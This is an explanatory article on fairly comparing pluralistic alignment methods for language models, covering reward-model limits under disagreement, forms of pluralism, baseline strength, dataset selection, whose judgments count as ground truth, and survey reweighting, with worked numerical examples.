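# How to compare pluralistic alignment methods fairly: strong baselines and unbiased evaluation

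## What pluralistic alignment methods do and how a comparison can mislead

Pluralistic alignment is a branch of research on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Alignment means making an AI system behave in line with human intentions and values. People disagree about politics, morals, manners and even how long an answer should be. Yet most alignment work, as Sorensen (2025) pointed out in the lecture *Pluralistic Alignment*, assumes without saying so that there is a single set of intentions and values to aim at. Pluralistic alignment tries to make a model's behaviour reflect people's differing values or preferences instead of one averaged preference. A paper that proposes a method usually reports that it beats a simpler alternative. How much that result means depends on how the researchers built the alternative and how they scored the results.

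### How a reward model loses a disagreement

The standard way to train a language model on preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one. Researchers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y), which is higher for responses that people tend to choose. They then adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error procedure that makes high-reward responses more likely. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common shortcut, learns from the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model.

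The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the rewards to the choices. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The chance that the annotator picks A depends only on the margin, which is the difference between the two rewards. A margin of zero gives a 50% chance, and a margin of 2.2 gives about 90%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

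The formula contains one reward function for everybody. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists this as an assumption that annotators with different preferences violate. Suppose Amira and Ben compare two answers to a question about traffic policy. Amira picks the answer in favour of car-free streets nine times in ten, and Ben picks the answer against them equally often. A reward model fitted to Amira alone gives the favourable answer a margin of +2.2, and one fitted to Ben alone gives it −2.2. If each contributes half the data and the researchers drop the names, the favourable answer wins 50% of the comparisons and the fitted margin is zero, just as it would be if neither of them had a preference.

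The problem remains when the groups are unequal in size. If there are four Amiras to every Ben, the first answer wins 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and the margin settles at about 1.05. A single lukewarm supporter of car-free streets would have produced the same margin. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that Bradley-Terry can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin. Reinforcement learning then makes things worse for Ben, because it always pushes the model towards the higher-reward answer, however small the margin.

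In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but isn't given to the reward model, such as who made the judgment. They proved that a pooled model (one model trained on everyone's data without knowing who gave which judgment) ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response wins against the others. This measures how often people prefer a response, but not how much it matters to them. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 80% of users each lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and 20% each gain 10, showing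 it raises the average benefit by 1.2 points but loses four out of five comparisons.

Researchers who keep the names can fit Amira's and Ben's preferences separately. Without the names, collecting more pairwise comparisons does not solve the problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone are not enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population, which takes rankings of three or more responses.

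### Three meanings of "pluralistic"

*Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) divided pluralistic alignment into three forms, and later surveys have kept its terms. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. In its hypothetical city, 50% of residents want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

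Overton pluralism means covering the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window" of political science, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic reply to the streets question sets out all three positions, and the test is whether any is missing, regardless of the percentages. The danger is false balance, in which a badly drawn window gives a fringe claim the same standing as a serious one.

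Steerable pluralism means following a stated perspective. For example, if a user asks for an answer that puts access for people with limited mobility first, the model should reason from that priority throughout. A change in the answer is not enough to show that the model has done this, since the new answer may reflect a stereotype of the perspective rather than what its holders think.

Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as a particular population does, so someone has to specify the population first. If asked the streets question a thousand times, the model should favor broad expansion about 500 times, exemptions about 300 times and the status quo about 200 times. This is useful for simulating a survey but much less useful for customer support. It also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

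A model can achieve one of these without achieving another. If it lists all three positions in every reply, it has perfect coverage but gives no distribution of answers to compare with the residents'. A model that instead picks one position per reply can match the residents' proportions, but no single reader sees the whole range. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may be unable to satisfy every definition at once.

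Personalization, which adapts a model's output to one identified user, is a different goal. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as maximizing expected reward separately for each user u, where the reward r(x, y, u) takes the user as a third input. A system could do this well for every customer and still reveal nothing about what the city's residents think overall. Conversely, a perfectly distributional model would give a resident who wants to keep current access her own view only one time in five. Work on the two goals uses the same datasets and many of the same methods, so papers on one often borrow their baselines from the other.

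### The main families of methods

Wu and Bodhwani sort methods by whether information about people enters the system through the input, the trained parameters, or the step that combines outputs. Many methods use more than one of these.

Prompting changes only the text the model receives. In persona prompting, that text describes a person or group, sometimes only by country of residence, and includes an instruction to answer as that person or group would. Prompting needs no training and costs almost nothing to run, so it is the natural method to try first.

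In-context conditioning also works through the prompt, but it supplies examples of a user's or group's past judgments instead of a description, and the model has to infer the pattern from them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies this idea to reward models. It assumes a separate Bradley-Terry reward for each type of person and infers a new person's reward from a few of their choices.

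Other methods make the reward model depend on the user. Some add a small set of parameters for each person to a shared network, but these are hard to fit when most people have given only a few judgments. Others train one network with an extra input that represents the user, either a written profile or a list of numbers inferred from past choices, as Variational Preference Learning does. A related approach ignores user identities and predicts a distribution of rewards for each response. Fang and colleagues use a mean and a variance, and they show that comparisons alone cannot determine these, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves each predicted choice unchanged. They therefore add labels that record whether a response meets each of two quality thresholds.

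A fourth family uses several cooperating models. In Modular Pluralism (Feng and colleagues, 2024), a main model works with smaller ones, each fine-tuned on text from a particular community. According to *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), the main model summarises the community models' replies for Overton pluralism, selects one of the replies for steerable pluralism, and merges the community models' word-by-word probabilities for distributional pluralism.

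Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the language model's parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that fit the target. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses both to train models to follow a stated perspective. Some versions prioritise the satisfaction of particular groups. For example, MaxMin-RLHF, as summarised in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), puts the worst-served group first during training. A few methods don't fit neatly into any of these families. *VISPA* (2026), for instance, steers a model's internal activations towards selected values while it generates an answer.

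### Strawman baselines and evaluator bias

A baseline is the method that a new method is compared with. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats it as an experimental control, which is better than thinking of it as a rival. Like the placebo in a drug trial, it shows what would have happened without the change being tested.

A strawman baseline is weaker than the one a competent user of that approach would have built. A team can create one unintentionally by spending months on its own method, running the alternative once with default settings, and reporting the difference. It may also leave out a simple method that would have done nearly as well. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) warns that omitted or poorly tuned baselines can make a gain overstated or illusory. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from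 a network of algorithm researchers, recommends giving the baseline the same treatment as the method under study, including tuning.

Evaluator bias is any feature of the ground truth, metric or judge that favours one method for reasons other than the quality claimed. It can make a comparison misleading even when the baseline is excellent. For the streets question, the ground truth is biased if a language model simulating invented residents wrote the "correct" answers and the new method uses that same model to simulate residents. A metric that counts the positions a reply mentions without checking whether real people hold them rewards padding. A judge that scores long answers higher favours whichever method writes more.

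### Why pluralism makes both harder to avoid

Unlike an arithmetic test, the streets question has no answer key until the researchers decide whose judgments to collect and which form of pluralism to score. Both decisions can determine which method wins before any testing begins. For example, a method designed to present every position will look poor on a test that requires one answer per reply. Researchers also have few conventions to follow. Xie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that personalized alignment had no universally acknowledged benchmarks. Tests for Overton pluralism, such as OvertonBench, have appeared since, but without a common list of required baselines. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) argues that in an unrelated area of machine learning that also lacks standard baselines, the choice of baselines can substantially change a new method's apparent advantage, and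 there is no obvious reason why pluralistic alignment would be different.

A comparison can also mislead when the methods receive different information. In an ordinary benchmark, every system reads the same question. Pluralistic methods often receive different facts about the people they serve, and a better score may come from those facts alone. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes an "unaligned baseline" whose prompt asks the model to choose between two answers without mentioning the attribute that the choice should reflect. This is a good floor because it shows what the model does by default. It would become a strawman only if a reader took it for the best that prompting can do.

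A comparison can also favor the baseline. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) compare a model trained on their global values dataset with several alternatives. One alternative prompts a model with only the user's country, while another adds that country's scores on nine cultural dimensions, which come from the evaluation criteria. The researchers call the second a strong baseline for that reason. Beating it would be impressive, but losing to it would be hard to interpret because the prompt contains part of what the test measures.

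The last difficulty is turning many people's scores into one number. Suppose one method gives eight residents a satisfaction of 0.9 and two residents 0.2, while another gives all ten 0.7. The first has the higher average, 0.76 against 0.70, but its worst-off residents score 0.2 instead of 0.7. Choosing between these measures means deciding how much a majority's gain can excuse a minority's loss, and more data will not settle that. The same choice is built into the methods' training objectives. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that every objective of this kind works as a hidden voting rule. A method designed to put the worst-served group first will probably look mediocre on an average, even if it works as intended.

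### The order of decisions

A fair comparison therefore involves a series of choices. Their order matters because early choices constrain later ones, and because a team that picks its summary score after seeing the results can nearly always find one that favors its own method.

1. State the claim: which form of pluralism, or personalization, the method should improve, and whether the available data can test it.
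2. Choose the people whose judgments define a correct result.
3. Choose the rule that combines their scores into one.
4. Build the baselines, beginning with the best prompt that a competent person could write.
5. Give every method the same facts about the users, or measure what the extra facts are worth.
6. Match the training data and the computing budget.
7. Tune the baselines with as much care as the new method.
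8. Check that the metric does not repeat the objective that the new method was optimizing.
9. Test the judges, human or machine, for tastes that have nothing to do with the claim.
10. Decide how to measure uncertainty, and fix the analysis before looking at the scores.

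## Stating the claim and checking that the data can test it

"Our method makes the model more pluralistic" is hard to test, because at least one of the many available measures will probably improve. A testable claim names the form of pluralism, whose judgments it concerns, the alternative the method should beat, and the smallest difference that would matter. For the car-free streets question, a team might write: "For both car owners and residents without cars, our method brings the model's answers to questions held out of training at least 0.05 closer to the group's survey answers, in total variation distance, than giving the same model a written description of the group." Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions. It equals the share of answers that would have to change for the two sets to match, so 0.05 means five answers in a hundred.

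What a win shows depends on the alternative the method is compared with. Beating a model that knows nothing about the residents is much easier than beating one that has a good description of them, and readers can believe a paper has shown the second when it has only shown the first.

The margin should depend on the intended use. For personalization, a gain of 3 percentage points means three more correct predictions in every hundred choices. Before it has any results to defend, the team can decide whether that gain justifies storing people's histories.

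### Which people, and which form of pluralism

Wu and Bodhwani built a grid for the first two parts of the claim, with the three forms of pluralism as rows and three kinds of human reference as columns. The human reference is the people whose judgments define a correct result. They can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup defined by attributes such as age. Of the 70 works in the survey, only 29 specify both a form of pluralism and a human reference. Some of these 29 make several claims, so the grid has 38 entries.

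| | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

One person coded the works, and the counts cover only works found in the search, so a zero doesn't prove that nobody has studied the combination. The other 41 works are not necessarily worse. Many concern personalization, which falls outside the grid because it targets a single user.

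The coding rules are useful as a checklist. A paper belongs in the subgroup column only if it compares the model with that subgroup's own judgments. Putting a person's age and gender in the prompt doesn't qualify, and neither does using a dataset that records them. The dataset also needs enough answers from each group to estimate what the group thinks, and that number shrinks quickly when researchers combine attributes. The answer options also limit what researchers can test. If a survey offered residents only "expand" and "expand with exemptions", researchers can't use it to test whether a method represents people who want to keep current access.

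The type of pluralism a paper names is not a reliable guide to what it tested. Wu and Bodhwani reclassified one evaluation framework from distributional to Overton pluralism, contrary to its original description, because it measures whether a model covers the range of human answers, not how often the model gives each one. Anyone who chose baselines by the original label would have picked methods for a different problem.

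### How a perfect total can hide two wrong groups

The human reference matters because a model can match a population exactly and still be badly wrong about every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size and a question with two answers. Suppose the groups are residents without cars, 80% of whom want more car-free streets, and car owners, 20% of whom do. A model that predicts 20% support among residents without cars and 80% among car owners still gets the overall figure of 50% right.

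Across the whole city, real support is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%. The model's prediction is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, which is also 50%, so its total variation distance from the city is zero. For residents without cars, the distance is ½(|0.2 − 0.8| + |0.8 − 0.2|) = 0.6, and it is also 0.6 for car owners. The errors cancel because the model overestimates support in one group by as much as it underestimates it in the other.

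A baseline that ignores the groups and predicts 50% support for both ties with this backwards model on the city-wide score. The baseline does better on the group scores, with a distance of 0.3 from each group compared with the model's 0.6. But a test that only checks whether the answer changes with the group would rank the backwards model higher, since the baseline's answer never changes. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend measuring how much closer the model gets to the group's real answers when it is given the group. Here that improvement is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, so the group information made the model worse.

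A team can report just the city's total if that is all it claims to reproduce, but if it makes a claim about car owners, it has to compute the score from car owners.

### Room for personalization

Before training anything, a team can check how much personalization could improve on a pooled model. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this the room for personalization, meaning the gap between what a pooled model can achieve and the upper limit set by how consistent people are with themselves. The paper uses three quantities to describe a dataset.

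- The share of contested items is the proportion of response pairs on which at least one user disagrees with the others. A pair is highly contested if at least 30% of users disagree with the majority.
- Majority-vote accuracy is how often a given user's choice matches the majority's choice.
- Self-consistency is how often a user would make the same choice again.

Majority-vote accuracy serves as a proxy for the pooled model's accuracy. The pooled model has no information about who is asking, so it has to rank the two responses the same way for everyone, and the majority's ranking agrees with the most people. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) proves a version of this by showing that an ordinary reward model amounts to majority voting.

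Dong and colleagues computed these quantities for three datasets. Reddit TL;DR contains human judgments of paired summaries of Reddit posts, and they used the five most active annotators. Personal-LLM uses eight existing reward models as simulated users. P-SOUPS is also synthetic, and its users have opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style. The last row below is the ceiling minus each user's majority-vote accuracy.

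| | TL;DR | Personal-LLM | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 5 people | 8 simulated | 6 simulated |
| Contested pairs | 49% | 87% | 100% |
| Highly contested pairs | 27% | 16% | 98% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 0.81–0.87 | 0.33–0.93 | 0.51–0.59 |
| Ceiling | 0.90 (assumed) | 1.00 (by construction) | 1.00 (by construction) |
| Room, in points | 3–9 | 7–67 | 41–49 |

On TL;DR, then, even a perfect personalized method could gain only 3 to 9 points over a perfect pooled one, so a team that claimed a 15-point gain from personalization on this dataset would be claiming more than is possible. On P-SOUPS, the maximum possible gain is at least 41 points for every user.

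The share of contested pairs can mislead on its own. In Personal-LLM, 87% of pairs are contested, but one simulated user disagrees with the majority on 67% of pairs, which is enough to make those pairs contested. A method could therefore get much of the available gain by handling that one user well.

Majority-vote accuracy is too high in small groups because each person's own vote helps decide the majority. The published shares are enough for a rough correction. If all five TL;DR annotators had judged every pair, 51% of pairs would have been unanimous, 22% would have split four to one, and 27% three to two. Average majority-vote accuracy would then be 0.51 + 0.22 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.6 = 0.85, which fits the reported range. Without their own vote, someone on the larger side of a three-to-two pair faces a two-two tie among the others, and someone on the smaller side is outvoted three to one. If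 a coin flip settles the ties, agreement on those pairs falls from 60% to 30%, and the overall average falls to about 0.77. The average room grows from 5 points to 13. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), a study of how people compare faces, handles the same problem by computing one bound with each participant's own judgments and another without them. Computing both would be sensible here too.

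### Where the ceiling of 0.90 comes from

Nobody measured the TL;DR annotators' consistency in this study. Dong and colleagues note that psychologists consider a Cronbach's alpha of 0.7 to 0.9 desirable for survey responses, and conclude that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. But Cronbach's alpha is a reliability coefficient. It measures how closely the items of a questionnaire vary together, not the percentage of choices a person would repeat. Two series of coin flips agree half the time, yet their reliability is zero. For choices that split evenly between two options, a correlation of 0.90 between two sittings corresponds to 95% agreement.

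Reliability coefficients set ceilings on correlations. For example, *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) takes the square root of one as the highest correlation that an ideal model could reach with people's average ratings. A ceiling on accuracy for paired choices needs a different calculation.

Direct measurements are rare and give less favorable results. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of chatbot responses and then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Agreement was 74% where the original preference was strong and 59% where it was slight. With so few cases, the overall figure could easily be off by 10 points in either direction.

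A model can predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them, because both sittings contain errors and the model is scored against only one. Suppose each person has a stable preference and reports it correctly with probability q. The two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is q² + (1 − q)². A rate of 68% gives q = 0.80, and a model that knew everyone's true preferences would be right 80% of the time. This estimate is rough, since participants could also answer "about the same" and error rates surely vary between pairs. People repeat strong preferences 73.9% of the time, which by the same formula puts the limit on accuracy at about 85%. The paper's reward model predicts 72.8% of these preferences, so it is further from the limit than a comparison with 73.9% would suggest.

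If the ceiling were 80%, TL;DR would leave no room for improvement, because majority-vote accuracy there is already higher. The figure of 3 to 9 points therefore depends heavily on the ceiling, which nobody checked. This doesn't show that TL;DR is useless, since the two studies involve different people and tasks.

Inconsistency also inflates the contested share. If five people with identical tastes each gave the wrong answer one time in five, they would all agree on only 33% of pairs (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵). The other 67% would count as contested, a larger share than on TL;DR, even though there would be nothing to personalize. Only repeated judgments can separate this noise from real disagreement. Asking a few dozen participants to judge some pairs twice takes little work compared with training eight kinds of model, and it should probably be standard.

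### What the method comparison found

Dong and colleagues then tested eight approaches, most built on LLaMA-2-7B, a small language model from 2023. The table shows average accuracy with the largest training sets.

| Method | TL;DR | Personal-LLM | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Pooled reward model | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Separate reward model per user | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
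| Personalized RM | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Variational Preference Learning | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Group Preference Optimization | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| User's ID added to the prompt | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Retrieval of the user's past choices | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Training a separate reward model for each user is about the simplest form of personalization, and on the two synthetic datasets it beat every other method except Personalized RM. Personalized RM, which learns a representation of each user together with preferences that all users share, scored 2 to 6 points higher than the per-user models. Its advantage depends on having enough data. With 1,000 training samples on P-SOUPS, Personalized RM scored 0.55 and the per-user models scored 0.74.

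Retrieval performed at chance. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the 7B model's limited ability to learn from examples in its prompt, so the result is weak evidence about how retrieval would perform with current models.

The order changes on TL;DR, where the per-user models did worse than the pooled model, which did slightly worse than a reward model with no training on the dataset. Personalized RM scored highest, at 0.68, but every method fell far below the 0.81 to 0.87 that a model would score by always predicting the majority's choice. A better pooled model could therefore have beaten all of them without learning anything about individuals, so Personalized RM's 4-point lead over the pooled model may come partly from learning shared tastes better.

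In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) predicted the judgments of 32 trained annotators from examples of each person's earlier decisions. Their method was up to 9.9 percentage points more accurate than an LLM judge that saw no examples. But one person's decisions also show the judge how annotators in general approach the task, so part of that gain may not come from learning about the individual. Annotators' predictability was related to how far their judgments diverged from the consensus.

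The comparison also shows why the claim has to specify which users it concerns. For the Personal-LLM user who usually disagrees with the majority, the pooled model scored 0.35, Personalized RM 0.57 and that user's own model 0.71. The method with the best average was therefore not the best for the person whom personalization might help most. For new users, Group Preference Optimization was the better choice. It learns during training how to infer preferences from a few examples, and it reached 0.83 with 30 judgments from each new user, close to the 0.85 of per-user models trained on full data.

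A claim should also include what must not get worse. Dong and colleagues tested the models on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, and report a "personalization tax" of up to 20% on safety and reasoning. The per-user models trained on P-SOUPS fell from 0.92 to 0.82 on safety and from 0.84 to 0.77 on reasoning. The pooled model, which was trained on the same data without personalization, fell further, to 0.70 and 0.58. On TL;DR the per-user models lost nothing. The loss therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on this kind of data, and "personalization tax" is a misleading name. Readers can notice this only because the pooled model was included as a control.

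### How the choice of dataset can manufacture a gain

Personalized RM's lead over the pooled model was 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on Personal-LLM and 4 on TL;DR. A paper could therefore present the same method as a breakthrough or a modest improvement, depending on which dataset it reported. As Dong and colleagues predicted, the lead was mostly larger on datasets with more room for personalization.

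The measured gain from personalization depends heavily on how often users in the test data disagree. Suppose users agree on some pairs, which every method predicts perfectly, and split evenly on the rest, where a pooled model gets 50% and a personalized one 80%. Personalization then gains 30 points if the test contains only split pairs, but 3 points if one pair in ten is split, as might happen in ordinary use. The disagreement in P-SOUPS comes from the design of its simulated users, so the size of the gain there partly reflects that design choice.

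Filtering real data can have the same effect. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark from real conversations. It kept users with at least five preference pairs, used a language model to select questions with potential for personalization, and then kept only pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed. This left 131 of the 13,383 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. Pairs that divide LLM judges are by construction hard for one of the baselines, an LLM judge with no information about the user. That baseline scored between 54% and 57% on the Chatbot Arena portion.

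Ryan and colleagues also included a pooled reward model fine-tuned on the unfiltered data. It scored 68% to 71% on that portion, while none of the three earlier personalized methods exceeded 61%. Adding their own personas to the fine-tuned model changed its accuracy by less than the margin of error. Without the pooled model, the comparison would have made personalization look much better.

The Chatbot Arena data has another limit. Because users ask their own questions, there are hardly any pairs of responses that several people have judged, so nobody can compute a majority vote or how much personalization could help. The only baseline available is then the trained pooled model. A gain over it is weaker evidence that the method has learned about individuals, because a better pooled model could also score higher.

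Other benchmarks openly select for conflict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) draws on three areas where tastes vary widely, including arts and lifestyle, and generates response pairs that are meant to differ only in how well they follow the user's preferences. This is a good test of whether a reward model can detect such differences at all, which TL;DR could hardly show, but it doesn't measure how often the differences matter to users. A paper can fairly use a high-conflict dataset if it limits its claim to such cases ("when users disagree this much"), reports what share of the original data the filters kept, and also gives the gain on unfiltered data.

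The choice of dataset can also work against personalization. Someone who wanted to show that a pooled model is good enough could test it on TL;DR, where even perfect personalization would add little. Tastes also vary between datasets as well as within them. *PRISM-X* (2026) cites evidence that Reddit users prefer informal responses, while participants in PRISM, an international study of chatbot preferences, dislike them. A result from one group therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other.

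The amount of data per person can change the baseline's strength even when the level of conflict stays the same. The per-user models in Dong and colleagues' comparison had between 1,000 and 100,000 training samples. *EXACT* (2026) includes a similar baseline for ten PRISM users with about 20 preference pairs each, and it scored between 50% and 59%. Beating that baseline supports a claim about people with about 20 preference pairs, and the claim should be worded that way.

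## Choosing whose judgments count as correct

A claim about car owners needs judgments from car owners, or from people who can credibly stand in for them. Researchers often decide whose judgments to use when they hire annotators, and Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that papers usually mention this decision in an appendix and never return to it. The main groups they can choose from differ in what their judgments can show.

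| Whose judgments | What they can show | Main cost | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of the system | Whether answers suited the people who asked | A working product with real traffic | People who never used it or gave up on it |
| Members of the group | What that group prefers | Recruitment, especially for small groups | Members whom recruiters can't reach |
| Representative survey sample | How common each view is in a population | A polling firm and thousands of respondents | Groups too small to appear in useful numbers |
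| Hired annotators | What people who accept such work prefer | Hourly wages | Most of the public |
| Experts | Whether an answer meets a professional standard | High wages and scarce time | People who live with the standard but didn't write it |
| Simulated people | Whether a method can recover preferences that researchers built in | Computing | Everybody real |

The rows overlap. If a hired annotator owns a car, her ratings can also count as a car owner's, provided the researchers ask about car ownership and store her answer with her ratings.

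Experts and the public can disagree without either being careless. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, for *DICES Dataset*. A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of conversations. In nearly all of these cases (30% of the total), the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. The experts came from the team that writes the rating guidelines, so their labels are better evidence of whether a reply breaks the rules than of what the public finds harmful. Scoring against the expert labels would favour more cautious methods than scoring against the majority vote.

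### Why an outsider's guess is a different measurement

Suppose a team can't find enough residents with limited mobility, so it asks other residents what those people would want from the car-free streets plan. The answers measure what the other residents believe about people with limited mobility. If they assume that anyone who walks with difficulty depends on a car, they will mark opposition to the plan as correct, even though some people with limited mobility might welcome a street without traffic. A language model trained on text written by the same public may well make the same mistake, and would then get a high score for it.

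Members of a group and outsiders react differently even when nobody is guessing. Goyal and colleagues, cited by Aroyo and colleagues, found statistically significant differences when they compared toxicity ratings from African American and LGBTQ raters with ratings from people in neither group. Those raters all gave their own reactions, so the study didn't measure how accurately outsiders can guess members' reactions. A team that has to rely on guesses can check them by recruiting even a few dozen members of the group and comparing their answers with the guesses.

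### Sampling frames and weights

A sampling frame is the pool of people researchers can sample from. For PRISM, the frame was the English-speaking workers on Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 of them, born in 75 countries. They set quotas so that each world region would have similar numbers, and drew British and American samples to match census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. The full sample still skews white, Western and educated. People who speak no English could not take part, and no later calculation can recover what they would have said.

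Weights can correct a sample that includes the right kinds of people in the wrong proportions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, write the population's answers to a question q as

D(q) = Σ w_h F(h, q),

where F(h, q) is the answer of respondent h and the weights w_h add up to 1. With no correction, every respondent has the same weight. To correct the proportions, a team multiplies each person's weight by their group's share of the population and divides it by the group's share of the sample.

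Wu and Bodhwani give the same calculation for groups. The population's distribution of answers is the sum of each group's distribution multiplied by that group's share of the population. They note that this works only if the groups cover everyone and don't overlap. A team can't combine a result for women with one for people over 65 this way, because women over 65 are in both groups.

Some samples are deliberately out of proportion to the population. For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, which makes the groups easier to compare. But the unweighted average of their ratings doesn't represent the views of the American public, and nearly half of the final raters belonged to Generation Z. Researchers need to weight the ratings from a sample like this to match a country's population before using them to estimate its views.

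### How reweighting can reverse a result

Suppose 100 annotators rate two methods' replies to questions about the streets plan, and each method's score is the share of its replies they find acceptable. Residents without cars make up 80% of the annotators but only 40% of the city's population. The numbers are invented.

| | Residents without cars | Car owners | Annotators (80/20) | City (40/60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
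| Method A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Method B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Among the annotators, method A scores 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.74 and beats method B by 5 points. With the same ratings but the city's proportions, A scores 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.62 and loses by 5 points. Setting the two averages equal shows that A wins whenever residents without cars make up more than 60% of the population, so a reader who knows the local figure can tell which method to prefer.

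The correction makes the result less precise. Each of the 80 annotators without a car gets a weight of 0.5 (0.4 / 0.8), and each of the 20 car owners gets a weight of 3 (0.6 / 0.2). A standard approximation in survey statistics divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, the 100 annotators provide about as much information as 50 unweighted ones. The result also depends heavily on the 20 car owners, and weighting assumes that they resemble the city's other car owners. That assumption is probably wrong if the team recruited them through a cycling club's newsletter.

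Weighting also requires choosing a target population. If the method will be used in a planning chatbot, the team could weight to match the city's residents or the people likely to use the chatbot. Researchers should report which population they chose, because the choice can change which method wins.

### What the main human datasets can support

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. The most important newer dataset is Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). The table compares these two datasets with PRISM and DICES-350, the part of DICES in which every rater judged every conversation.

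| | OpinionQA | DICES-350 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands per poll, US | 104, US | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, in five countries |
| What they judged | 1,498 multiple-choice questions | Safety of 350 conversations | Replies to their own prompts | Sets of four replies |
| People per item | Typically thousands | 104 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
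| Well suited to | Distribution of opinions | Group differences over safety | Individual tastes on contested topics | Disagreement over the same replies |

OpinionQA has the strongest sampling of the four, with survey weights and results for 60 demographic groups. But it records opinions on subjects such as abortion and automation, and a method could reproduce a group's opinions and still write replies that nobody in the group likes. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that models were about as far from American opinion on most topics as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually moved it only modestly closer to that group's opinions. These models are long out of date, so the survey answers are now more useful than the models' scores.

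DICES shows how a quality check can change the reference group. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters for DICES-350 and removed 19, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Their demographic counts imply that this removed 14 of the 61 men but 5 of the 62 women. Most of the exclusions may well be justified, but someone who sincerely considers every conversation safe would give the same labels as someone who marks them all safe without reading. A paper should therefore report who was in the sample before and after filtering.

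In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, talked to some of the 21 models and rated the replies on a sliding scale. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took about 70 minutes, or roughly £16,000 in wages for all 1,500 people. The main limitation for pluralism is that only one person rated each conversation, so if two participants prefer different models, they may have different tastes or may just have asked different questions.

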